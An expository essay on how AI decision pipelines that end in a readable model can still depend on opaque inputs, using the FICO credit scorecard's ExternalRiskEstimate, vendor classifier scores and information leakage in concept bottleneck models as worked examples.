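# Opaque Upstream Components in Otherwise Transparent AI Systems

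## How a readable model comes to depend on unexplained inputs

An AI system that makes or supports a decision is often a pipeline, a chain of components in which the output of one is an input to the next. Components earlier in the chain are called upstream and later ones downstream. A bank's lending system, for instance, may pass an applicant's credit records through another company's scoring program, then feed the score into the bank's own model, which estimates the chance of default. The last model in a pipeline can be simple enough for a person to read in full and still use numbers or texts that none of its users can explain. This raises the question of how much anyone can understand or check when only part of the system is readable.

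In the plainest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how it combines its inputs into an output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and work out its output for a given input. It calls a model decomposable if a person can analyse each part separately, such as a feature (an input variable) or a weight, and it counts its linear models as decomposable because they put one weight on each feature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets a stricter standard, requiring each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Some models with highly engineered or anonymous features fail this test even if their arithmetic is simple.

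A component is opaque if its user cannot explain its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attributes this to functions that are either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Missing documentation is another cause. Either secrecy or complexity is enough on its own, so a ten-line formula is opaque to everyone outside the company that keeps it secret, and a neural network is opaque to nearly everyone even when its weights are public.

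### The pipeline as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw such systems as directed graphs. Each node is a component, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the second depends on the first. The components with an arrow straight into *v* are the parents of *v*. Its ancestors are all the components from which some path of arrows leads to *v*, and *v* is a descendant of each of them. One of their examples is a hiring tool. A program that reads scanned pages feeds a text-extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts the quality of a candidate, which feeds the hiring tool itself. The hiring tool has one parent and three ancestors. (Their graphs also take in datasets and fine-tuning, where an arrow stands for training and not for data that flows at each use.)

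They write the downstream component as a composite function:

$$f_v(x) = h_v\big(x, f_{p_1}(x), \dots, f_{p_n}(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the raw input, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the parents of *v*, *h*ᵥ is *v*'s own calculation, and *f*ᵥ is the calculation of the whole chain up to and including *v*. Someone who reads a scorecard sees *h*ᵥ, but the applicant's result comes from *f*ᵥ, which is a different function if the scorecard has parents.

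Hopkins and colleagues point out that the developer of a component usually knows its parents, perhaps its grandparents, and seldom the full graph. Two ancestors may therefore interact, or draw on the same data, without anyone downstream knowing. Different organisations also control different nodes. An upstream owner who updates a model can break the components that depend on it, and in some cases no change the downstream developer makes to *h*ᵥ will restore the old behaviour.

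### Four common opaque inputs

**Pretrained embeddings** are lists of numbers by which an already trained model, usually one built for general use, represents texts, images or other items. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes text embeddings as a backbone of many language systems, especially those that involve search. The user can see the numbers but not what each one stands for. If a logistic regression puts a weight of 0.4 on the 212th number, a reader can multiply the two but learns nothing about the text from the result. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) concludes from work on applications for domain experts that even a regression can be impossible to understand if its features are. A downloaded embedding model stays the same until the user replaces the file, but users have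 no such assurance with a model behind another company's web service.

Some researchers replace the anonymous numbers in a text embedding with answers to yes/no questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scheme in which a sentence about a study of exercise becomes [1, 0, 1] for "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?". The paper's own version has 213 questions at its most general level and 13,914 at its most specific. The answers are much easier to read, but they still depend on a black-box embedding. For each question, a language model answered yes or no for a sample of 100 texts, and the researchers trained a regression model to predict those answers from the texts' ordinary embeddings. For a new text, the system first computes the black-box embedding, then uses the regression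 models to predict the answers from it.

**Retrieved documents.** A retriever selects documents to place before a language model. The user cannot see why it chose these passages over others, even though this input looks like the least opaque of the four because the user can read each passage. In many systems, the choice depends on a similarity score between the embedding of the query and the embedding of each document, and Opitz and colleagues single out those scores as hard to explain. The input varies with the query, and it can also change for the same query if someone adds to or edits the collection.

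A language model that works as an agent calls other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator, and continues from what they return. A log can show the arguments sent and the output returned, but the tool's own code and data usually stay hidden. A tool call also involves tool names, tool descriptions and schemas (the required format of a call). OpenAI's developer guide to moderation lists these, and OpenAI's screening of tool-calling requests does not cover them. The same call can also return a different answer later, sometimes because the correct answer has changed, as with an exchange rate, and sometimes because the tool's owner has altered the program, and the output alone may not show which.

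**Third-party classifier scores.** The same guide describes OpenAI's moderation service, which takes a text or an image and returns a flag and, for each category of harm, a score from 0 to 1 that represents the model's confidence. A developer can use these scores in a rule that anyone can read, such as "hold every post that scores above 0.8 for violence", but can't see how the model arrived at them. The scores can also be misread. An image sent without text always scores 0 for harassment because the service checks only text for that category, so the 0 means that the image wasn't checked for harassment.

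These scores also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced an earlier upgrade to a model based on GPT-4o, with scores calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. After an upgrade, a rule that catches posts scoring above 0.8 may catch a different set of posts, even though the rule itself has not changed.

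### The FICO scorecard

Credit scores are an older input of this last kind, and one is used in a model that its builders presented as fully readable. FICO, the Fair Isaac Corporation, produces the credit score that most large American lenders use. For its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, run with Google and five universities, it released anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. The amounts ranged from $5,000 to $150,000, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The data cover 10,459 borrowers, with 23 features for each. The task was to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind on a payment at least once within 24 months, as slightly more than half did.

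Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) entered a scorecard, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They argued that a black box was unnecessary because each of the 23 features "is itself interpretable", so the algorithm did not need to construct its own representation. They sorted the features into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four features each. Within a subscale, each feature earns points according to the range its value falls in. A logistic function converts these points into a probability of default for that subscale. A second logistic function, applied to a weighted sum of the ten probabilities, gives the final risk.

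One subscale contains a single feature, ExternalRiskEstimate. Higher values mean lower risk, and the team constrained the model to respect that direction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, print the numbers behind it. The model adds 0.782 points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if below 76 and 0.768 if below 81, and it adds −1.094 whenever the value is present at all. Summed for each range, this comes to:

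| ExternalRiskEstimate | Points toward default |
|---|---|
| below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 and above | −1.094 |

An applicant with a value of 33 meets every condition and gets 1.799 points. (The 2018 paper gives the same 1.799 points for a value below 63.) In the worked case, the subscale then gives a default risk of 81.9%. In tenfold cross-validation, the readable scorecard was right 73.8% of the time, at least as often as the neural networks, random forests and boosted trees that the team tried. It also won a FICO recognition award.

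A reader can check all of this with a pocket calculator, except where the 33 came from. Most of the other features are counts, percentages or lengths of time, such as the months since the last late payment, but ExternalRiskEstimate is itself a risk score. The scorecard team's 2021 paper calls it a consolidated version of risk markers. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include someone who worked at FICO, says that FICO computed it from all the credit bureau information and that it resembles the FICO score. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) attributes it to "a third-party service", so the published descriptions do not agree on who made it. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a public copy of the data, refers readers to FICO for the full feature descriptions.

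If the feature is close to a FICO score, its ingredients are partly known. FICO publishes the broad weights of its score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. The calculation itself is proprietary, as Chen, Lin and colleagues complain in the same paper that uses the feature. There is also more than one version of it. The column is fixed in the challenge data, but a working lender would buy its scores from a vendor, and Equifax's *The Most Predictive FICO Scores Ever* advertises a suite with two general versions and separate ones for car loans and bank cards. A gap of 50 points between a classic FICO score and a rival company's VantageScore is "not uncommon", according to Equifax's *Credit Risk*, so a lender cannot assume that cut-offs fitted to one score will work for another.

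The opacity of ExternalRiskEstimate matters because the feature is a major one. Davis and colleagues tested a single rule that labels a borrower a bad risk whenever ExternalRiskEstimate is below 72, and it was right 70.71% of the time. The full scorecard reached 74.12% in the same test, so everything else in it adds only about 3.4 percentage points. In *Heloc credits*, a student project on the same data, Kurzelewski and Radzikowski trained boosted decision trees and found the feature about nine times as important as the next one. They could also predict its value from the other features, but with an average error of 5.5%. At a value of 70 that is nearly four points, and the scorecard's middle ranges are only five to seven points wide, so such an estimate would often put an applicant in the wrong row of the table.

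In the graph, credit bureau records reach the scorecard by two routes. They supply the 22 other features and, according to Davis, ExternalRiskEstimate as well. A late payment therefore adds an exact number of points through the delinquency subscale and probably an unknown number more through the risk estimate, so the delinquency points probably don't show its full effect.

Researchers reached different conclusions about this column. The scorecard team counted it among the interpretable features. Davis and colleagues conceded in a footnote that it may not be interpretable by itself, but kept it because it is widely used. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski chose a model without it because a score computed from other features doesn't help a customer work out how to get the loan. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (a different Chen), also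 removed it, "because it was opaque". They were concerned that consumer scores in general can hide discrimination from the people they describe.

Part of the disagreement is over what "interpretable" means. A loan officer knows what a low ExternalRiskEstimate signifies and which way it moves the result, and for some purposes that is enough to call the feature interpretable. Zytek and colleagues argue that the term is too vague to be much use until someone specifies which property of the feature a particular user needs. An applicant, for example, needs to know what to change. In one explanation that Chen, Lin and colleagues generate, the model predicts high risk for all 700 people whose ExternalRiskEstimate is 63 or less and whose revolving balances are at least 73% of their credit limits. The applicant can see how to change the second condition, but learns from the first only that another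 model had already rated them a poor risk. It is unclear whether the scorecard should be called transparent when anyone can verify that a value of 33 adds 1.799 points but nobody who uses it can explain why the value is 33.

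## What the transparency of one part says about the whole

People who call the credit scorecard transparent rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full:

1. A person can follow how the model combines its inputs.
2. Each input has a name.
3. A reader learns from the name what the input measures.
4. So a person who reads the model understands its decision.

The conclusion is about the whole pipeline, from credit records to decision, but the first step is only about the last component. If every component were readable, a patient person could work through them in order, but when an upstream component is unreadable, the reader can rely only on the names of its outputs.

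"Understands its decision" also covers three separate questions: how the model combined the inputs, what each input means, and why an input has the value it has in this case. Take an applicant whose last late payment was four months ago and whose ExternalRiskEstimate, a risk score from outside the model, is 33. Anyone can see exactly how the scorecard combines the two by looking up the points and adding them. The meaning of "months since the last late payment" is also clear, and its value comes from a dated credit bureau entry that the applicant can ask to see and dispute. But a loan officer knows perhaps half of what ExternalRiskEstimate means, because the public descriptions don't specify what kind of default it predicts or over what period, and nobody at the lender can explain why it is 33.

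### Readable and disclosed

A person can follow how a model combines its inputs only if the model is simple enough to read and they are allowed to see it. A system can meet one condition without the other. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in large language models, classifies models as transparent if their weights are public, but adds that models with so many parameters are not inherently interpretable.

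Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, deal with the reverse case, a lender whose model is easy to read but secret. The model is a set of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The lender owes each refused applicant a true reason, but a rival who collects enough reasons can rebuild the model. Their solution is to pad the reason. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the lender tells a 20-year-old applicant "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Formally, with *f*ᵣ as the set of conditions in the rule and *e* as the set in the explanation, they call *e* faithful if

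$$f_r \subseteq e$$

An algorithm then picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people as possible within a length limit. Everyone who meets the padded conditions really is refused, so the reason is true in this sense. Zhong and colleagues point out in its defense that the lender could have split its rule into one for the young and one for everybody else without changing a single decision. But the reason is still a poor guide to what would help. The applicant may conclude that age counted, yet would be refused again a year later, at 21 and with the same income.

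Rudin's earlier definition of a black box included any proprietary function, however simple, so the meaning of "interpretable" has shifted here from a model that outsiders can read to one whose owner can give exact reasons. This shift is useful for pipelines because a vendor could keep its formula secret and still give the lender a reason with each score, instead of an unexplained score of 33.

A readable model can also contain numbers that its readers cannot explain. Philosophers distinguish inference-opacity, where experts who inspect a model cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output, from training-opacity, where they cannot tell how the model's parameters came out of its training data. Size alone can cause inference-opacity, because nobody can take in a decision tree with a million branches, even if each branch is simple. Training-opacity tends to come from training in small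 steps whose order affects the result, and even a network with two parameters can have it. A small decision tree normally has neither problem, because a person could in principle rebuild it from the data by hand. On the credit scorecard, a value of 33 adds 1.799 points because of the training data and the fitting procedure, which the printed card does not show. A lender that buys a risk score from another company faces both kinds of opacity. It would need at least the formula to remove the inference-opacity, and the training data and procedure to remove the training-opacity.

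People can misread even a small model that they can see in full. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the feature at its root as the most important, though it may not be. They conclude that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. The argument for transparency fails at step 2 for one of their examples, a sparse linear model trained on embeddings, because its inputs have no names.

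### What a reader can learn from a name

The scorecard's inputs do have names, and most of its apparent clarity depends on them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that the same is true of most models people consider readable. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these wets the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Every calculation would come out the same if someone replaced the words with random strings. With other words, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Wentworth concludes that a node called "tree" in such a model is no easier to check against real trees than an unnamed neuron in a neural network, though the name can mislead people into thinking it is.

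Commenters replied that the argument covers only one side of interpretability, because a person can still trace how the parts of a decision tree produce its output, whatever the parts stand for. They also argued that names in hand-built models are not arbitrary, since "season" comes from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Size matters too, because five unnamed quantities are much easier to investigate than 5,000. Wentworth agreed that the problem is far worse in machine-generated models, but argued that it also arises in large programs written by people, where a variable can come to represent something other than what its name suggests and cause a bug.

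The most useful exchange was about a tree detector that only looks for green pixels. One commenter called it interpretable because anyone can predict that it will fail in a bare winter wood. The reply was that a person who reads its output as "tree" is still misreading it. Both points seem right insofar as the first is about how the detector works and the second is about what its output means.

A feature's name is informative when someone can trace it to a simple source, such as a calendar or a valve sensor. This is true of most of the scorecard's features, but not of ExternalRiskEstimate, because the lender has no such source to consult.

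Zytek and colleagues based their similar view, that models are "only as interpretable as their features", on work with experts in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In the clearest case, child welfare, a linear regression with more than 400 features gave each report of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. In a series of user studies, the staff who screen these reports saw how much each feature had contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary words. One expert noticed that "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" lowered the risk significantly, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The feature may measure how little the agency knew about the family,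 but a reader can't tell that from its name.

This evidence comes from one team's projects, mostly with tables of data and expert users, so it does not show how often names mislead people elsewhere. The team's vocabulary is still useful. It calls a feature readable if users know the words, understandable if it refers to something real that they can reason about, trackable if they can follow it back to the raw data, and simulatable if they could recompute it from those data. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it might be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. In the team's invented example of predicting a car's top speed, a composite feature called "quality" is readable, understandable and plausibly related to speed, but neither trackable nor simulatable. ExternalRiskEstimate is similar, because a loan officer can discuss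 it sensibly but cannot trace it back to the records behind it.

Two of the three questions have counterparts in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a paper on models that make decisions from named concepts. It calls a model causally opaque to users who cannot understand the structure of its decision process, and semantically opaque to users for whom its features have no interpretable meaning. One of its examples is opaque in neither sense but is still misleading. A model classifies a pictured number as odd or even using two concepts, the number and its colour. The names are correct and the structure is visible, but colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even, so someone could understand the decision fully and still form a false belief about numbers.

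Publishing the formula might not settle what a score means either. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) warns that people may learn which features of the world a model tracks and still find those features inscrutable or gerrymandered. For example, a credit score that combines payment history, debts and the age of accounts could fail to measure any single thing, even if every ingredient is known.

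### Two labels change places

Suppose a lender uses a model with two inputs, both scores from 0 to 100 that the lender buys from vendors. The documentation calls input A "payment risk" and input B "identity-fraud risk". The model computes 2A + B, and the lender refuses anyone above 75. An applicant with A = 40 and B = 10 gets 90 points, so the lender sends a refusal letter explaining that 80 of those points came from payment risk.

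If someone now swaps the two names in the documentation and changes nothing else, the applicant still gets 90 points and the model is just as accurate on past cases, but the letter gives identity fraud as the reason. According to the new letter, the applicant should prove their identity instead of paying down debts. Both letters follow correctly from a model that anyone can read, and studying 2A + B will not show which of them is true.

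If the inputs had been age and income, somebody would have noticed an applicant aged 45,000. Readers know roughly what values to expect for familiar quantities, which gives them some check on whether the inputs are named correctly. They have hardly any such check when the inputs are two vendor scores on the same scale.

In a worse version, the names stay the same but an engineer swaps the two vendors' feeds. The applicant's total drops to 2 × 10 + 40 = 60, and the lender approves the loan. The model's formula and documentation have not changed, so someone reading them would find nothing wrong. In the notation for pipelines, *h*ᵥ (the last component's own calculation) is the same, but *f*ᵥ (the calculation of the whole chain) has changed. The lender might notice that its predictions had got worse, a warning it would not get if only the names were swapped.

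Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a formal version of the problem. They count a function *m* as interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, the user runs *m* and translates the output into human terms. On the other, the user translates the inputs and reasons from there. With τ for the translation and *h* for the user's own reasoning (not the *h*ᵥ of the pipeline), the condition is

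$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The definition makes interpretability depend on a translation, and the right one may not be the obvious one. In one example, a model decides whether a digit is even using two concepts with Latin names, *nulla* (zero) and *unum* (one). Given a picture of a zero, it marks *unum* as present and *nulla* as absent, and correctly answers "even". Translating *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one" satisfies the condition, so correct answers are not evidence that the names are right. To find and fix the swap, somebody has to test which digits activate which concept and then rename the concepts. The test examines the step from picture to concept, which is upstream of the part that people can read.

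### The thermometer objection

Every explanation leaves something unexplained. A nurse who reads 39.2 °C on a thermometer may not know how it works, and few doctors could reproduce the chemistry of the blood tests they act on. If nurses and doctors can still understand their decisions, it seems unfair to expect more of a loan officer who uses a risk score.

History supports this objection. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that Fahrenheit had a working mercury thermometer more than a century before physicists firmly established the conservation of energy, though it adds that precise construction and calibration do draw on theories of heat. Readers raised similar examples in response to Schliesser's (2026) *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, an essay on processes whose steps the person responsible cannot survey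 in time. One reader asked whether MRI scanners, refrigerators and pasteurised milk were opaque too, since he could not explain any of them. Another replied that his own ignorance was irrelevant, because when milk spoils, dairy experts can work backwards to the cause. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent and depends on the circumstances.

The objection is right that users need not be able to explain every input themselves. But a nurse's trust is not the only reason to rely on a thermometer.

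An alcohol thermometer has a known target. According to Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, it can serve as a measuring instrument only if there is a public temperature scale and somebody has reliably produced some of the temperatures on it, so that the thermometer's marks can be set against them. Older devices called thermoscopes could only rank things as hotter or colder. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with clarifying the difference between the two devices. On the evidence available to a lender, ExternalRiskEstimate is closer to a thermoscope, because it ranks borrowers but has no public unit that would make the step from 60 to 70 equal to the step from 70 to 80.

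Lenders can compare the score with what borrowers later did. A single cut-off on ExternalRiskEstimate classifies about 71% of borrowers correctly, which shows that the score predicts default among people like those in the data, but not what it measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about psychological questionnaires. Even when the answers fit a statistical model well, psychologists need further work, such as comparison with other procedures, to find out what the questionnaire measures.

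Thermometers also allow independent checks. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated would be circular, because the thermometer relies on expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to avoid this by calibrating the thermometer against an instrument that works on another principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. A laboratory can likewise test the same blood by a second method. Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence when they might share a bias, as credit scores often do. Two rival scores computed from the same bureau file will both fall if the file contains a late payment that never happened, so their agreement would not expose the error.

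The last difference is stability. Mercury expands with heat the same way every year. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that instruments that learn from data lack such a fixed relation between input and output. Their behaviour depends on training data and modelling choices that users often cannot see, and an update may make two nominally identical systems differ. Calibration may then hold only for data like those used in the test. A secret formula that nobody retrains could be as stable as mercury, but the lender would have to trust the vendor that it had not changed or keep resubmitting the same test cases.

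None of these advantages came with the first thermometers. Nobody could choose the most accurate one without knowing the true temperature, which they needed a thermometer to find out. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the encyclopedia summarises, describes a long series of corrections in which instruments and the concept of temperature improved together. People could come to trust opaque components in a similar way, and this process is further along for some components than for others. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on such components calls for new principles. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks scientists' grounds for relying on deep learning are philosophically novel. *Of Opaque Oracles* denies that such reliance raises any new problem for the theory of how people depend on one another for knowledge, and uses AlphaFold2,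 a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as its example. AlphaFold2 suits that argument because laboratories can determine many of the same shapes by experiment, whereas a lender has no comparable second way to find out an applicant's risk.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Temperature meets this condition, so a nurse can explain a thermometer reading of 39.2 by saying that the patient has a fever, without mentioning the instrument. Even a perfectly reliable risk score does not measure a future default in this sense, because the default cannot cause a score that a vendor computed beforehand. Some present trait, such as creditworthiness, may cause both the late payments on file and the later default, but somebody has to show that the trait exists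 and that the score depends on it. Until they do, an applicant who asks why the estimate is 33 needs an answer about the formula and the records that went into it.

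## Learned inputs that carry more than their names say

A lender has to take the name of a vendor's score on trust, but a builder who controls the upstream component can train it to produce inputs with ordinary names, such as "has stripes" or "black wings", and check them against labels written by people. The result is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts from raw data and then decides from those concepts alone. Even if the names are right and the predictions are accurate, the inputs can carry information that the names don't mention, which researchers call leakage.

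### From picture to concepts to answer

Much of the research uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The usual version describes each bird with 112 yes/no concepts, and the task is to name the species. The model does this in two steps:

1. An encoder, usually a deep neural network, turns the photograph into one score per concept, often a probability between 0 and 1.
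2. A head, often a single linear layer, multiplies each score by a weight for each species, adds up the results and picks the species with the highest total.

The encoder is opaque, but a person can read a linear head. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) breaks a decision into the contribution of each concept. In one example, the strongest evidence that a bird was a rose-breasted grosbeak was that its belly and breast lacked a solid pattern. A user who disagrees with a concept score can also overwrite it (an "intervention"), and the head then recalculates the answer.

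Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels and the head learns to predict the answer from the true labels, so neither affects the other. In sequential training, the head learns from the scores of the finished encoder. In joint training, the two learn together by minimising

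$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{answer}}$$

where the two *L* terms measure errors in the concepts and in the answer. If λ is 0.01, concept errors count for only a hundredth of their normal weight, so the encoder can lower the total by adjusting its concept scores to hint at the answer.

### Tigers and zebras

Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras in a set of pictures with equal numbers of each, using only the concept "has stripes". Both animals have stripes, so the concept alone can't improve on chance. But the encoder outputs 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras. Both scores correctly mean "yes", so the encoder's concept accuracy is 100%. A head that answers "tiger" whenever the score is above 0.85 is also right every time. Rounding both scores to 1 reduces the head's accuracy to chance.

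Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one quantity tells us about another. It is the uncertainty about the answer, *H*(*Y*), minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the input. Two equally likely animals make one bit of uncertainty. With *C* for the true concept and *Ĉ* for the encoder's score,

$$I(C;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(\hat{C};Y) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A concept score has task leakage if it tells more about the answer than the true concept does:

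$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

A score can also reveal too much about another concept. Suppose the model has a second concept, "has a mane", which is true of the zebras and false of the tigers. Knowing that an animal has stripes says nothing about its mane, because all the animals have stripes, but a stripes score of 0.8 gives the mane away. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this inter-concept leakage as

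$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

where *i* and *j* are two different concepts. It can help the model as a kind of backup, because the head can recover a badly predicted concept from the scores of others.

The tiger example is artificial, but Parisini and colleagues produced something similar in a small experiment. They trained models on two yes/no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either was true. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept itself.

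To measure task leakage, they subtract *I*(*C*;*Y*) from *I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*), divide by *H*(*Y*), count negative results as zero and average over the concepts. The stripes score gets 1, the maximum. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

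The two measures can disagree. If "has a mane" is one of the concepts, the true concepts already identify the animal, so the second measure is 0 even though the stripes score still identifies the animal too. A score might also lose one bit about its own concept and gain one bit about something else that matters to the answer, in which case the subtraction could give 0 while the second measure would include the extra bit.

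### Testing for leakage

Another test needs no estimate of mutual information. If a model is more accurate than the true concepts allow, it must be getting information from somewhere else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, using eight broad concepts. One concept, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a model that knows only that an item is a top cannot tell which kind it is. A classifier given the true concepts was right 60.0% of the time, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 91.2% of the time. When the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

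The test detects leakage only in models that exceed the limit. After the researchers added concepts for the seasons, the true concepts identified every class, so no model could exceed the limit, even if it leaked. The same is true of CUB with all 112 concepts.

A head that relies on leaked information should also do badly when given the true concepts instead of the scores it learned from. Parisini and colleagues compared each model's own head with a new head trained on the true concepts, testing both on the true concepts. In the table, the gap is the new head's accuracy minus the original head's. The datasets are artificial. A logit is the unbounded number that a model converts into a probability.

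| Dataset and model | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy, logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

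The last two models score the same on the usual measures, since both get every concept and every answer right. But the second model's head is right only about a third of the time when it receives the true concepts, so a user who corrected its concept scores by hand would make its answers much worse. A large gap between a model's accuracy with its own concept scores and with the true concepts is good evidence of leakage, but a small gap doesn't rule it out, because some designs respond well to corrections and still leak.

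A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores contain almost no extra information, but they don't explain its decisions.

### Concepts named by one model and scored by another

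Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, so some builders leave it to other models. In a "label-free" concept bottleneck model, a language model writes the list of concepts. CLIP, which represents images and texts as comparable embeddings, measures how similar each image is to each concept's name. The builder trains a layer to reproduce these similarities and puts a linear head on top. One opaque model therefore chose the names of the head's inputs and another supplied the values used to train them, even though the head looks as readable as before.

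In November 2026, Park tested whether such a model needs its concept names to be meaningful. The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts written by a language model. Park shuffled the concept values among the training images, so that each image received another's values, and retrained the models. The values no longer carried any information about the image or its class, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should have been right about 1% of the time. A model restricted to yes/no concepts was right 1.0% of the time, while the label-free model was right 65.3% of the time, slightly more than the 64.8% it achieved with the correct values.

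Presumably the 892 continuous scores preserved much of the original image embedding, and the head learned to predict the class from them regardless of their names. The label-free method normally discards concepts that its layer predicts badly, and Park had to turn this filter off because it would have removed all the shuffled concepts. A builder who used the method as intended would therefore notice a problem. But the result means that a label-free model's accuracy is no evidence that its names are correct.

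Park also set the concepts of correctly trained models to their reference values, a few at a time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 143 concepts, the accuracy of the model with yes/no concepts rose from 86.8% to 89.3% after 50 corrections. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, so its head must have relied on something that the corrections removed. The reference values came from CLIP, which may be wrong about what an individual image shows.

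Nobody can calculate *I*(*C*;*Y*) without human labels, because *C* is missing. Parisini and colleagues suggest measuring leakage on datasets that have these labels, by giving a label-free model the annotated concepts in place of its own. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a label-free model identified 74.06% of CUB birds correctly, but warns that its concepts may not match the annotators' vocabulary. An expert who corrects "black wings" may therefore be changing a number that represents something slightly different.

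### Removing leakage and what it costs

Leakage tends to occur when the concepts omit information that would improve the prediction and the encoder can include that information in the concept scores. In one example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to include information about spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks. In their experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

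Simplifying the head to make it easier to read can also make the concept scores less faithful to their names. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear head can't represent, the encoder can work out the combination itself and include the result in the scores. A head that was too simple increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

The most direct remedy is to use **hard concepts** by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, so that 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1. When the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task, this lowers accuracy only slightly. In Park's tests on CUB, accuracy was 67.5% with probabilities and 67.3% with hard concepts. On the clothing pictures, where the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy, two models with hard concepts scored 52.3% and 57.7%, while the leaky model scored 91.2%.

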